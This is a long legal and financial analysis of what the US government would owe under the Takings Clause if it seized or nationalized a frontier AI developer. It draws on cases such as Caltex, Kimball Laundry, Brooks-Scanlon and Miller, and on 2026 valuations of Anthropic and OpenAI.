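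The main modern case is *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for oil terminals that the US Army had destroyed in Manila. As Japanese forces advanced on the city in December 1941, the Army told several oil companies that it was requisitioning their terminals. It blew them up on December 31, as enemy troops were entering the city. After the war the government paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The judges compared the demolition to pulling down houses to stop a fire. They recalled a story that the Lord Mayor of London refused to pull down houses in 1666 for fear that the owners would sue him, and half the city burned.

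If officials deleted Firm F's weights when foreign agents were about to steal them, the government would have a strong defense under *Caltex*. That defense would be less certain in peacetime, or if the danger was months away, since the Court said each case depends on its own facts. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought that even in war the public should bear the cost of destroying one person's property for everyone's benefit.

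The decision is much less helpful to a government that wants to keep the model. The Court stressed that the Army had destroyed the terminals and had not taken them over for later use. In two older cases that supported payment, the Army had taken equipment to use it, and the Court distinguished them on that ground.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) points the same way. California had given union organizers a right to enter farms for three hours a day, 120 days a year, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a taking. It listed three kinds of entry that normally require no payment:

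- a one-off trespass;
- an entry that long-standing law already allowed, for instance to end a nuisance, avert an imminent disaster or carry out a lawful search;
- a reasonable safety inspection that the owner must accept in return for a permit.

These exceptions would probably cover inspectors who test Firm F's model or officials who rush into a data center to disconnect it, but they would not obviously cover officials who stay and run the model for the state's own purposes. The Court added that how long an appropriation lasts affects only how much the government owes.

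### When the state uses the model itself

The cases therefore support the claim that a ban on releasing a dangerous model is not a taking, but they do not show that the state can then have the model for next to nothing. Kansas did not start making Mugler's beer itself, and Virginia left the cedar owners their timber. If the Pentagon runs Firm F's model to find flaws in enemy software, it has acquired a valuable tool, and the reason for not paying Mugler no longer applies.

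The government's best reply is that compensation covers what the owner has lost, however much the state has gained. If Firm F could never lawfully have sold the model, it has lost only a product it could not sell. This argument is good if the ban applies to every developer and would exist even if the state had no plans to use the model, but poor if the same law bans private release and transfers the model to the state on the same day. The ban would then be a way of lowering the compensation, and courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the taking itself when they decide what the owner is owed.

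The ban would also have to be very broad to make the model worthless, because Firm F might still use the model for its own research, license it to vetted customers or rent it to the government. Congress could forbid these uses too, but a rule that lets only the state run the model is hard to distinguish from an acquisition.

A takeover also covers far more than one model. If an order never to run the new model would cost Firm F $800bn, the government could use the danger argument to reduce its payment by at most that much. It would still owe $1,000bn for the data centers, the older models and the rest of the business. In this example, that happens to equal the pre-trigger value. A ban that also covered all future models of similar ability would leave the company worth much less.

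### What Congress paid for nuclear technology

Congress faced a similar choice after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited private possession and use of nuclear energy technology, so on the danger argument the owners had nothing they could lawfully sell. The act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission title to all fissionable material, the substances that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and revoked patent rights over making such material or using it in weapons. Congress still promised the owners just compensation in both cases.

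The act even covered substances that the commission might later classify as fissionable. Once it did, their owners would lose title and receive compensation. This was an early form of conditional nationalization, triggered by a scientific finding.

The best-known patent claim came from Enrico Fermi and the physicists who had worked with him in Rome. They had patented a way of making radioactive substances with slowed neutrons, and the method became important to the atomic program. According to most accounts, the group claimed $10 million and settled for $300,000 in 1953. A court set neither figure, so they are weak evidence of what a judge would award for an AI model. But the government did pay for an invention whose main use it had closed to private business.

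Congress let private companies back into the nuclear industry under licence in 1954, and the new act treated a ban differently from a takeover. The owners of the Barnwell plant received nothing when the commission would not let them open it. The Justice Department acknowledged in its brief that the act would have required just compensation if the commission had occupied or operated the plant.

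## Buying the whole company, its controlling shares or its assets

How much the state owes depends on what it takes. It could buy all of an AI developer's shares, buy only the shares that carry control, or take assets such as the weights and chips and leave the company with its owners. Taking only the controlling shares looks by far the cheapest option, and at Anthropic those shares have no claim on profits.

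### A company with 100 million shares

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each, all with equal voting rights. The government could take every share for $200m, or 51% of them for $102m, which would be enough to hire and fire the board and the executives. The US government already holds stakes in 40 companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes these stakes as bids for control. In 2008 the government took 79.9% of the insurer AIG.

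Porcaro then discusses companies that separate votes from profits. The table shows his imaginary company with one added special share that has all the voting power and no right to dividends.

| What the state takes | Price at $2 a share | What private holders keep |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 million shares | $200m | Nothing |
| 51 million shares | $102m | 49 million shares, worth $98m before the seizure |
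| One special share with all the votes | No market price | All 100 million ordinary shares, worth $200m before the seizure |

The government may not save the full $98m by stopping at 51%. Private bidders usually have to pay a control premium, commonly 20% to 40% above the market price, to win control of a company. At a 30% premium, the 51 million shares would cost $2.60 each, or $132.6m in total. The government would answer that small shareholders never had control to sell, so each has lost only $2 a share. That is a decent answer, but Porcaro expects shareholders to ask for a premium even if the government buys the whole company.

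The shares left in private hands may also fall in value. If the government took 51 of every 100 shares from each holder and the rest then dropped from $2 to $1.20, the holders would lose another $39.2m. When the government takes part of a piece of land, it normally owes the owner for any loss in value of the rest, which lawyers call severance damages. If a court applied the same rule to shares, the bill would rise from $102m to $141.2m. Porcaro thinks the remaining holders would have an easier case if the government shut the company down than if it ran the business much as before. After a shutdown they could claim the whole $98m their remaining shares had been worth, and if they won, the government would pay as much as if it had taken every share.

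### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). These Class A shares carry one vote each. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but normally no votes.

Control lies in two other shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

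- The single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. It lets them elect a majority of the board.
- The single Class F share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Neither share has any economic rights. Buying 51% of Anthropic's ordinary stock would not give the government control, because the Class F share would outvote it even if it bought every Class A share. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock cannot dilute the Class F share either. A levy like Sanders's would therefore have to override the company's charter to give the public half the votes.

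The government would probably need both controlling shares. With only the Class T share, it could appoint most of the directors, but the founders would still decide shareholder votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trustees would still choose most of the board if the government took only the Class F share.

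Even owning both the Class F and Class T shares might not give a government lasting control. The Class F share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the founders remain in the company that holds it. A government that took over that company and removed the founders might therefore lose its 50.1% three months later, unless Congress had overridden the rule. The Class T share has no expiry date, but its holder may have less freedom than the charter suggests. The trust's agreement was not public in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), but loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. A valuer would need to know whether it does before pricing the share.

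At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints every director and owns 26% of the stock, worth about $222bn at the March 2026 valuation. The government could in principle take the power to appoint directors and leave the nonprofit its stock. Like a landowner who has lost part of a plot, the nonprofit could then ask for severance damages if its stock fell in value. Anthropic's trust could not ask for these damages because it has no economic stake in the company.

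### What control is worth without profits

Porcaro expects a court to price Anthropic's two controlling shares above zero but perhaps far below the company's value. Several Supreme Court cases help show how wide that range is.

The best precedent for paying nothing is *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003). Washington State required lawyers to pool small client deposits and give the interest to legal aid. The Supreme Court held that even if this took the clients' property, the state owed them nothing, because the deposits would have earned no interest after costs if held separately. Anthropic's trust receives no income from its Class T share and exists to keep the company to its mission, so it would also have trouble showing a financial loss.

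*Boston Chamber of Commerce v. Boston* (1910) would also help the government. The city took land for a street. One party owned the land, and another had a right of way that made it almost useless for building. Together they asked for $60,000, the value of the land without the right of way. The Court allowed $5,000, its value with the right of way, because the Constitution did not require the city to pay as if one person owned everything. By the same logic, a government that took only Anthropic's controlling shares would not have to pay as if those shares also carried the right to the profits.

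The usual measure of compensation is fair market value, and some buyers would pay a great deal to choose Anthropic's directors. A cloud company could steer Anthropic's computing contracts, and a rival could slow Anthropic down, although the duties that controlling shareholders owe to the others would limit both. In 2010 the Canadian car-parts maker Magna International bought out its founder, Frank Stronach, whose family trust had about two thirds of the votes and less than 1% of the equity. The trust received cash and new shares worth about $863m, roughly 19 times the market price of the same number of ordinary shares. That was about an eighth of Magna's total value, and an eighth of Anthropic's would be about $190bn.

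That is one deal, and Stronach could have refused to sell. A court pricing a forced transfer might reach a much lower figure, especially if the charter stops the founders from selling their Class F share on its own. The premium investors pay for ordinary votes doesn't show what control is worth, because those votes don't bring control. Alphabet's non-voting shares trade only slightly below its voting ones, as Porcaro notes, because the founders can outvote everyone else.

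The founders have a better claim than the trust. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20bn at the offering price, and the Class F share helps them protect that investment. If the government took control and the stock fell by a quarter, each founder would lose about $5bn. They would still have to persuade a court to disregard the separate company that holds the Class F share for them.

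### What the other shareholders could claim

Anthropic's public shareholders would keep all their shares, so they could not show that the government had seized their property. They would have to argue that the change of control was a regulatory taking under the *Penn Central* factors. The prospectus would weaken their case because it states that Class A investors will generally be unable to affect any vote, and that the trust may use its powers against their economic interests. Still, investors who accepted the risk of control by independent trustees did not obviously accept the risk that the Pentagon would take control. A *Penn Central* claim would be credible if the government stopped the company from selling its models commercially and the shares lost nearly all their value, but it would probably fail if the shares fell by a fifth.

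Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would make a claim for breach of duty harder to win. Directors of such a company must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a holder with $2 million of stock in a listed company can sue over how the directors struck that balance, but the directors have wide discretion. A board could easily defend giving up revenue to keep a dangerous model off the market.

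The shareholders would have a stronger case if directors chosen by the government gave the government itself cheap access to the models. That is a plain conflict of interest, and the public purpose would do less to excuse it. Congress could shield the directors from liability, as the Sanders bill would. If Anthropic itself had a claim against the government, its board, which the government would have picked, would normally decide whether to sue. Shareholders would have to ask a court to let them sue on the company's behalf.

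Public shareholders might instead claim some of the money paid to the founders. During the Korean War, when steel was scarce, the controlling shareholder of Newport Steel sold his group's 37% stake to a syndicate of companies that wanted the steel. They paid $20 a share for stock that had never traded above $12. In *Perlman v. Feldmann* (1955), a federal appeals court made him share the premium with the other holders, because part of it was payment for the company's power to decide who got its steel during the shortage. Other courts usually let controlling holders keep their premiums, and Anthropic's founders, unlike the Newport Steel shareholder, would not have chosen to sell. But if the state paid $190bn for control of a scarce and powerful model, public shareholders would have a fair argument that some of that money belonged to the company.

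Porcaro calls the two-share seizure fairly novel and says a court might be skeptical of it. It would be cheaper at first than buying the whole company, but the government would not know its final cost for years. Buying all the stock would end most of these disputes, since no private shareholders would be left to complain about how the state ran the company.

### Taking the assets

The state could also take the company's assets instead of its shares. This might seem to let it pay for chips and buildings without paying for a successful business. Suppose Firm F is worth $1,000bn, but its chips, buildings and cash would fetch only $300bn if sold piece by piece. The other $700bn comes from its models and from having staff, customers and equipment that already work together. The value a company has as a working business, beyond that of its separate assets, is called its going-concern value.

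In 1942 the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, and used it for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes. The owners had no other plant, so they stopped serving their customers. They received rent of $70,000 a year and a sum for damage to the machinery, but nothing for the customers they had lost. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government also owed them for the going-concern value it had taken for those years. The laundry's "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and the likelihood that those customers would keep coming back, were worth something to a buyer.

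The government usually does not pay for lost business when it takes a building, because the owner can move the business elsewhere, but Kimball could not. The dissenters objected that the Army had taken a plant and had no use for the customer lists, but the majority looked at what the owners had lost.

An AI developer's claim would therefore depend on whether it could stay in business. If the government took one data center and Firm F rented another, the government would owe little beyond the value of the one it took. If it took all the computers and the only copies of the weights, Firm F would be in Kimball's position, and listing the assets one by one would not save the government much money. Copying the weights and leaving the originals would do far less damage to the business.

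People who deal with the company may get no compensation for their losses. In 1917 the Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy a large amount of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at less than the market price. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned all the plate that Allegheny would produce in 1918 and told Allegheny not to honor the contract. Omnia lost a large profit, but in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) the Supreme Court awarded it nothing, reasoning that the government had taken the steel and that the end of the contract was only a consequence.

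If the government took Firm F's models, a hospital group with a cheap three-year contract for them would probably be in Omnia's position, as would a cloud company that had expected years of rent. If the government took only the controlling shares in Anthropic, it would make a similar argument against the public shareholders, that their losses also resulted from its taking someone else's property.

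*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417bn in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800bn. If the government seized leased chips, it would have to compensate their owners separately. If it took only what Anthropic owned, the company would still owe its landlords, and shareholders would get whatever compensation was left after the company had settled with them. If the government bought all the shares instead, it would take over a company that still had those obligations.

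### Staff and contracts that can leave

None of the three routes gives the state everything that makes a developer valuable. Customers can leave when their contracts run out, and a supplier may have a right to end its contract early. Employees can resign, and their opposition can help reverse a board's decision. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

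John Allard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* gives the fullest account of what coercion could do to an AI developer. Allard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a company, argues that there is no formula for building the best models. The knowledge is spread among a few hundred researchers, much of it never written down, and many of the most important people are already rich enough to leave. Meta spent tens of millions of dollars per person on top researchers and still did not catch up with the leading American companies.

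He imagines the government first forcing a developer to hand over its current model, which better models surpass within a few months. The government then makes the company train a version without the original's ethical limits. Staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the new version takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and managers have to reorganize their teams. Investors worry about political risk, which makes it harder to raise money for computing contracts the company has already signed. The government provides guarantees in return for board seats. Customers gradually switch to competitors, so the company loses the usage data that helped it improve its models, and the state ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

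This is a thought experiment, and a popular government acting in an obvious emergency might keep more of the staff than Allard expects. The basic point is still persuasive. If Firm F was worth $1,000bn under its owners and only $600bn after the best researchers had left, the Treasury would still owe the owners $1,000bn.

*Kimball* suggests that Firm F could claim compensation for its researchers, even if the government objects that the firm never owned them. The laundry didn't own its customers either, and any of them could have switched to another laundry, but a buyer would have paid for the likelihood that they would stay. A valuer would treat Firm F's staff the same way, allowing for departures that an ordinary sale might cause but not for those caused by the seizure.

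Allard's scenario also shows how the government could lower the price before it takes anything. The company loses much of its value while the government is only making threats and demanding concessions. Shareholders could ask a court to ignore that loss, but they might struggle to prove that a contract dispute two years before the seizure was part of the same plan.

Taking only two controlling shares would be the cheapest legal route, but it could also do the most damage. Many employees own stock in the company. If the state let the remaining shares fall in value, these employees would lose money and have another reason to leave. The state would then have to spend some of its savings on bonuses to keep them. If it bought the whole company at a good price, employees would at least be paid for their stock.

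Allard accepts that this problem may shrink. Every leading developer is trying to automate its own research, and Mowshowitz calls this Anthropic's core business plan. Allard thinks a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives with mostly automated research would look more like a defense contractor. More of its value would then be in weights and chips, which the state could seize without losing much of what it had paid for.

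## Fair market value and how a court would find it for an AI developer

Whether the state takes Firm F's shares, controlling votes or data centers, somebody has to value them. The usual standard, fair market value, is fairly easy to apply to a house but much harder to apply to a company whose value depends mainly on profits it might make in the 2030s.

### What the owner has lost

In August 1917 the US government requisitioned hull No. 193, a ship that was about 19% complete. The Brooks-Scanlon Corporation had a contract to buy it for $831,630 and had already paid $419,500 of that. The war had raised the value of ships of this kind to $200 a ton, or about $1.72m for one of this size.

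In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected two ways of valuing a contract for an unfinished ship. A lower court had based its award on what the company had spent, about $474,000 including plans and architect's fees. Brooks-Scanlon wanted the value of a finished ship minus the installments it still owed, which comes to about $1.31m. According to the Court, the right figure was what somebody would probably have paid in August 1917 to take over the contract, knowing that the ship was unfinished and that wartime shortages might delay it.

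An AI model partway through training is in much the same position as hull No. 193. A buyer would pay for the chance that it turns out well, with a discount for the chance that it doesn't. The government owes what the company is worth, regardless of how much investors have spent. If they put $150bn into Firm F, the government would owe $1,000bn if that were the company's value, but only $50bn if it were worth $50bn.

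Courts measure compensation by what the owner loses, not by what the government gains. If Firm F's model would save the Pentagon $3,000bn, the shareholders can't claim that sum unless an ordinary buyer would also have paid for that value. Value created by the government's own demand raises separate problems. Owners also get nothing extra for sentimental attachment or unwillingness to sell, so a founder who would have refused $500 a share still receives the market price.

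In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), a case about a Chicago warehouse, the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts use market value "for want of a better standard". Courts can depart from it if the property has no market or if the market price is misleading. The Court also confirmed the usual rule against paying for lost business when the government takes land. That rule matters less if the state takes shares, because buyers of shares pay for expected profits.

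### Congress can make an offer, but a court has the final word

In the 1880s the Monongahela Navigation Company owned a lock and dam on the Monongahela River in Pennsylvania, which it had built with the encouragement of Congress, and charged boats a toll. Congress decided to acquire the lock and dam and instructed the valuers to leave the right to collect tolls out of the price. The company was awarded $209,000 on that basis.

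In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court reversed an award that left out the tolls a company could collect at its lock. The Court held that Congress can decide which property the public needs, but courts decide the amount of compensation and the rule for calculating it. Otherwise the government would set the price of what it was buying. Most of the lock's value came from the tolls, so the government had to pay for them.

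A trigger law could therefore contain a price formula, but the result would only be an opening offer. If the formula gave Firm F's shareholders $100 a share and a court found that they had lost $180, the government would owe them another $80 a share. Congress can pay more than the Constitution requires, and shareholders can accept less to avoid a long lawsuit. Some laws and treaties base the price on the value at an earlier date, but an American court would still have to decide whether the result was just compensation.

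### How the owners would get their money

To take land or buildings, such as a data center, the government can file a declaration of taking in a federal district court and deposit its estimate of the value. Title passes immediately. The owner can usually draw on the deposit while arguing for more, and a jury or a court-appointed commission may decide the amount. The 1931 statute that allows this covers land, so Congress would probably have to pass a similar one for shares.

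Without such a procedure, the owners would have to sue after the takeover. The Tucker Act of 1887 lets them bring a claim in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides without a jury. They have six years to file. The government can take the property before paying for it, as long as the owners have a reliable way of getting paid afterwards. The Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation with no fixed ceiling, normally covers judgments against the United States.

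On either route, the owners have to prove what their property was worth, and both sides hire expert valuers. It would be impractical for millions of shareholders to sue individually, but the Court of Federal Claims allows class actions. Each member has to opt in, so shareholders who ignored the notice of the suit might get nothing.

The owners are also entitled to interest if they are paid late. Under *Brooks-Scanlon*, this is the amount needed to make a late payment equal to a prompt one. At 4% a year, compounded, a bill of $1,000bn grows to about $1,217bn after five years. A government therefore doesn't save money by dragging out the case, at least if the court picks a realistic rate.

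The government might prefer to pay in bonds. Just compensation normally means money, and a bond is worth only what investors will pay for it. If the Treasury gave shareholders $1,000bn of ten-year bonds paying 2% a year when investors wanted 5%, the bonds would sell for about $768bn, leaving the shareholders $232bn short. Bonds paying the market rate would be much closer to cash, but the shareholders could still object that they never agreed to lend the government money.

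The Supreme Court considered a related issue in 1974, after Congress had arranged to pay several bankrupt railroads in securities of Conrail, a new government-backed company. The Court let the plan go ahead because the railroads could sue under the Tucker Act for cash to cover any shortfall. On that reasoning, Congress could probably start by paying Firm F's shareholders in bonds, but it could not use the bonds to reduce the total compensation.

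### Anthropic's share price

If a company's shares trade every day, the share price is the obvious place to start. Anthropic became the first major AI lab with such a price when its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company had sold them at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

News reports disagreed about what that price made the company worth. ABC News gave about $1.75tn at the close, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a figure $450bn lower for the same price. The difference comes from which shares are counted. *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh) explains that one count covers only outstanding shares, while the "fully diluted" count adds options, restricted stock units and other securities that could become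 shares later. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that headlines ranged from $968bn to $1.405tn when the company published its expected price range on November 10.

Dividing the reported totals by the share price gives about 13.2bn shares outstanding and 18.0bn fully diluted. The table applies both counts to the share prices from the first two weeks.

| Date and price | Price per share | Value on 13.2bn shares | Value on 18.0bn shares |
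|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.10tn | $1.49tn |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | $1.47tn | $2.01tn |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $1.28tn | $1.75tn |
| November 20, close | $88.91 | $1.17tn | $1.60tn |
| November 25, low | $73.85 | $0.97tn | $1.33tn |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | $1.60tn | $2.18tn |

The second-day close comes from Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), and the last two prices come from 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), a Chinese market report. Reports still disagreed about the company's total value in December. On December 3, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued it at nearly $2.2tn with the shares at $122.14, while 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave $1.57tn at $118.86.

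The compensation owed lies somewhere between the two columns. A state that bought the whole company would also have to pay option holders or replace what they had lost. But an employee with an option to buy at $20 gains only about $101 by using it when the share price is $121, so multiplying the full price by 18.0bn shares overstates the bill. Some stock units are also pay for work employees have not done yet.

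The bigger difficulty is how much the price moves. It rose by 64% between the low on November 25 and the close on December 3. On the larger share count, that is a rise of about $850bn in eight days, slightly more than the $800bn difference between Firm F's pre-trigger and trigger-date values, though nobody had announced a trigger. On December 4 the shares reached a new high of $124.17 and then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 in the morning, 17 minutes after the market opened, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

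Anthropic (2026) gives the final size of the public offering as 1.127bn shares, about 8.5% of those outstanding. With so few shares available to trade, a modest number of eager buyers can move the price of the whole company. A court could average the price over several weeks, but it would have to choose the weeks, and each side would know which ones favoured it.

As with Firm F, the share price is a poor guide in the weeks around a trigger. But it has a great advantage over the other methods because people have backed it with their own money.

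### The last funding round

OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. If the state took it over before then, a court would have to look at what investors had paid in private deals, and such prices go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's did in 2026. Its funding round in May valued it at $965bn. Its June share price implied about $998bn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026). By July, private trades implied $1.2tn, and in November the offer price for its listing implied about $1.5tn. By Zinner's account, the listing raised roughly $117bn after costs, which explains only a small part of the increase since May.

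The July figure was also weak evidence because almost nobody was willing to sell, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*. When few shares are sold, the price reflects what the keenest buyers would pay for those few, which may be a poor guide to the value of the whole company's shares. The same private market valued OpenAI at $908bn, compared with $852bn in its March round.

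Investors in a private company's funding rounds often receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If an investor pays $10bn for 1% of a company on those terms, the headline valuation is $1,000bn, but the ordinary shares are worth less than that valuation implies because they lack this protection. A valuer would have to price each class separately.

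The buyer may also want something besides the shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought about $26bn of Anthropic's non-voting stock alongside the listing. Zinner explains that Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, and that Google's purchase of about $10bn halved the $20bn of further financing that Anthropic could request from Google. These companies paid the public price of $83, so there is little reason to suspect a favor. In a private round there would be no public price for comparison, and a supplier might overpay for shares to secure a large order.

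### Comparable companies

Valuers often price a company by looking at similar ones. If listed restaurant chains sell for about twice their annual revenue, a private chain with $500m of revenue is probably worth around $1bn. The method needs enough similar companies and a steady figure to multiply, and AI developers have neither.

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.6bn in 2025 and $16.2bn in the first half of 2026. At $1.5tn, the company was worth about 325 times its 2025 revenue, or 46 times its annualised first-half revenue. A valuer who applied those multiples to OpenAI could get valuations that differ by a factor of seven, depending on the period chosen and OpenAI's own revenue growth.

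Profits are no steadier. Anthropic lost $104bn in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. Mowshowitz explains that about $80bn of its losses arose because its share price rose, which increased the recorded value of notes due to convert into stock. But its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9bn.

Comparing a developer with its rivals is also somewhat circular. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, expected investors to price OpenAI's offering against the profit margins that Anthropic disclosed. If a court then valued Anthropic by comparing it with OpenAI, it would partly be relying on Anthropic's own margins. A trigger would make the comparison worse, because a developer whose model has just met a dangerous threshold is, for the moment, unlike its rivals. If the same law applies to those rivals, their share prices may also already include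 the risk that the state will take them over next.

### Discounted cash flow

The remaining standard method values a company by the cash it will produce. The valuer forecasts the spare cash for each year, discounts each amount because money later is worth less than money today, and adds the results to get the company's value. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 now.

Suppose an AI developer will produce $8bn of spare cash in the coming year, roughly twice what Anthropic produced in the first half of 2026. That cash grows at a constant rate until year 10 and by 3% a year forever after. The discount rate is 10%. The table varies only the growth rate for the first ten years.

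| Growth until year 10 | Cash in year 10 | Value today | Share of value from after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | $41bn | $345bn | 68% |
| 30% a year | $85bn | $654bn | 74% |
| 40% a year | $165bn | $1,208bn | 78% |

Doubling the growth rate from 20% to 40% multiplies the value by three and a half. Nobody could show that either rate was unreasonable in an industry where revenue has recently grown several-fold in a year. Most of the value also comes from after year 10, when the models, the competitors and quite possibly the law will be very different.

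Professional estimates vary at least as much. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's $965bn valuation in May required revenue of $345bn to $450bn in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook estimated the margin at about 44% in the second quarter. If the margin fell below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. In October the research firm New Constructs said that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144bn (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Within weeks, investors were paying a share price that valued the company at more than $2tn.

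Courts have faced widely different valuations even of companies that are far easier to value than an AI developer. When Michael Dell and his partners bought out the computer maker Dell in 2013, some shareholders asked a Delaware court to set a fair price. Using cash-flow models, the shareholders' expert valued each share at $28.61 and the company's expert valued it at $12.68. The trial judge built his own model and awarded $17.62, above the $13.75 the buyers had paid. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision, largely because he had given no weight to the share price or the sale price.

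That was a dispute under state company law, but a federal judge pricing Firm F would probably also lean towards market evidence. For a listed developer, the judge would probably use an average share price from a period before news of the takeover, with adjustments that both sides would dispute. For an unlisted one, the judge would have to rely on old funding rounds and forecasts, and defensible valuations could easily differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

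### Conrail

The largest American test of these methods followed the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central, which ran much of the rail network in the Northeast. Several smaller railroads also went bankrupt. Closing them all would have cut off factories and power stations, so Congress created Conrail to take over the lines worth keeping. Conrail took them over on April 1, 1976, and a special court of three judges had to work out what the old owners were due.

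The two sides disagreed about what they were valuing. Federal planners started from liquidation value, which is what the track, land and trains would have fetched if the railroads had closed and sold everything, minus the cost of doing so. The bankrupt estates wanted the court to consider what it would cost to build the lines again, allowing for wear. They also claimed for losses because the government made them keep running trains after they went bankrupt. The planners' first figure was well under $1bn, while the estates asked for several billion.

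In 1977 the special court rejected rebuilding cost as the measure. It asked what the properties would have sold for if Congress had never stepped in, either as scrap or as working lines bought by other railroads. Answering that meant estimating which lines the regulators would have let the owners close, who would have bought the rest, and how far the price of scrap steel would have fallen as thousands of miles of track came onto the market.

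The judges never had to set a final value for the Penn Central. In November 1980, more than four years after the transfer, the government agreed to pay the railroad's successor company about $2.1bn, including interest. Both sides had good reason to settle, since the trial could have gone on for years and neither could predict the result. Other estates settled separately.

A court valuing Firm F would face the same kind of imaginary history, but with less evidence. Rails and locomotives have resale prices, and the Penn Central had been losing money for years, so there were few future profits to argue about. Firm F's value lies almost entirely in future profits. The one clear advantage over the Penn Central case would be a share price that investors had set before the takeover, but only if the company had listed.

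### The size of the bill

The Penn Central settlement came to about 0.3% of federal spending in fiscal year 1981. At the closing price on December 3, 2026, Anthropic was worth up to $2.18tn, which is about 31% of the roughly $7tn the federal government spent in fiscal year 2025 and more than that year's budget deficit of about $1.8tn. Relative to federal spending, buying Anthropic at that price would be about a hundred times as large as the Penn Central settlement.

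The net cost would be lower, because the state would get the company's cash. Anthropic held about $132bn in cash and securities at the end of June, before it added the money from the listing, according to EconoTimes. But it also has computing and infrastructure commitments, which Singh puts at nearly $901bn.

The Treasury would almost certainly borrow the money. At 4%, the interest on $2.18tn is about $87bn a year. The company's earnings might eventually cover that if it were as profitable as its shareholders had hoped, but probably not if the state had taken it over to keep its best model off the market.

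## Leaving out value that the government's own demand creates

On the day of a takeover, a company's share price may include value that exists only because the government wants the company. Speculators may have bought shares hoping for a generous buyout, or federal agencies may have bid up the price of the company's products in the emergency that led to the takeover. Under the project rule, courts setting compensation ignore changes in value caused by the taking or by the public project behind it. The valuer still prices the property as of the day of the taking, but as if the project had not affected the market.

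### Boomtown

In the 1930s the federal government planned a dam at Shasta, California, that would flood part of the Central Pacific Railroad, so about 30 miles of track had to move. By March 1936 surveyors had staked out possible new routes across land that was mostly uncleared brush. Buyers then divided the area into lots, and by December 1938 it had become a small town called Boomtown. That month the government took a strip of it for the railroad.

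In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the owners wanted the full December 1938 price. The trial judge had told the jury to leave out any increase that the project had caused since August 1937, when the government firmly committed itself to it. The Supreme Court agreed with the judge, because owners should not gain "by speculating on probable increase in value due to the Government's activities". Three of the owners had already drawn $850 each from the government's deposit. The jury awarded them less, so they had to repay the difference.

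The test in *Miller* is whether the land was "probably within the scope of the project" from the time the government committed to it. If it was, the owner is not paid for any increase in value that the project caused. If the government decides only later that it needs neighboring land, it has to pay for any value that land gained from being near the project.

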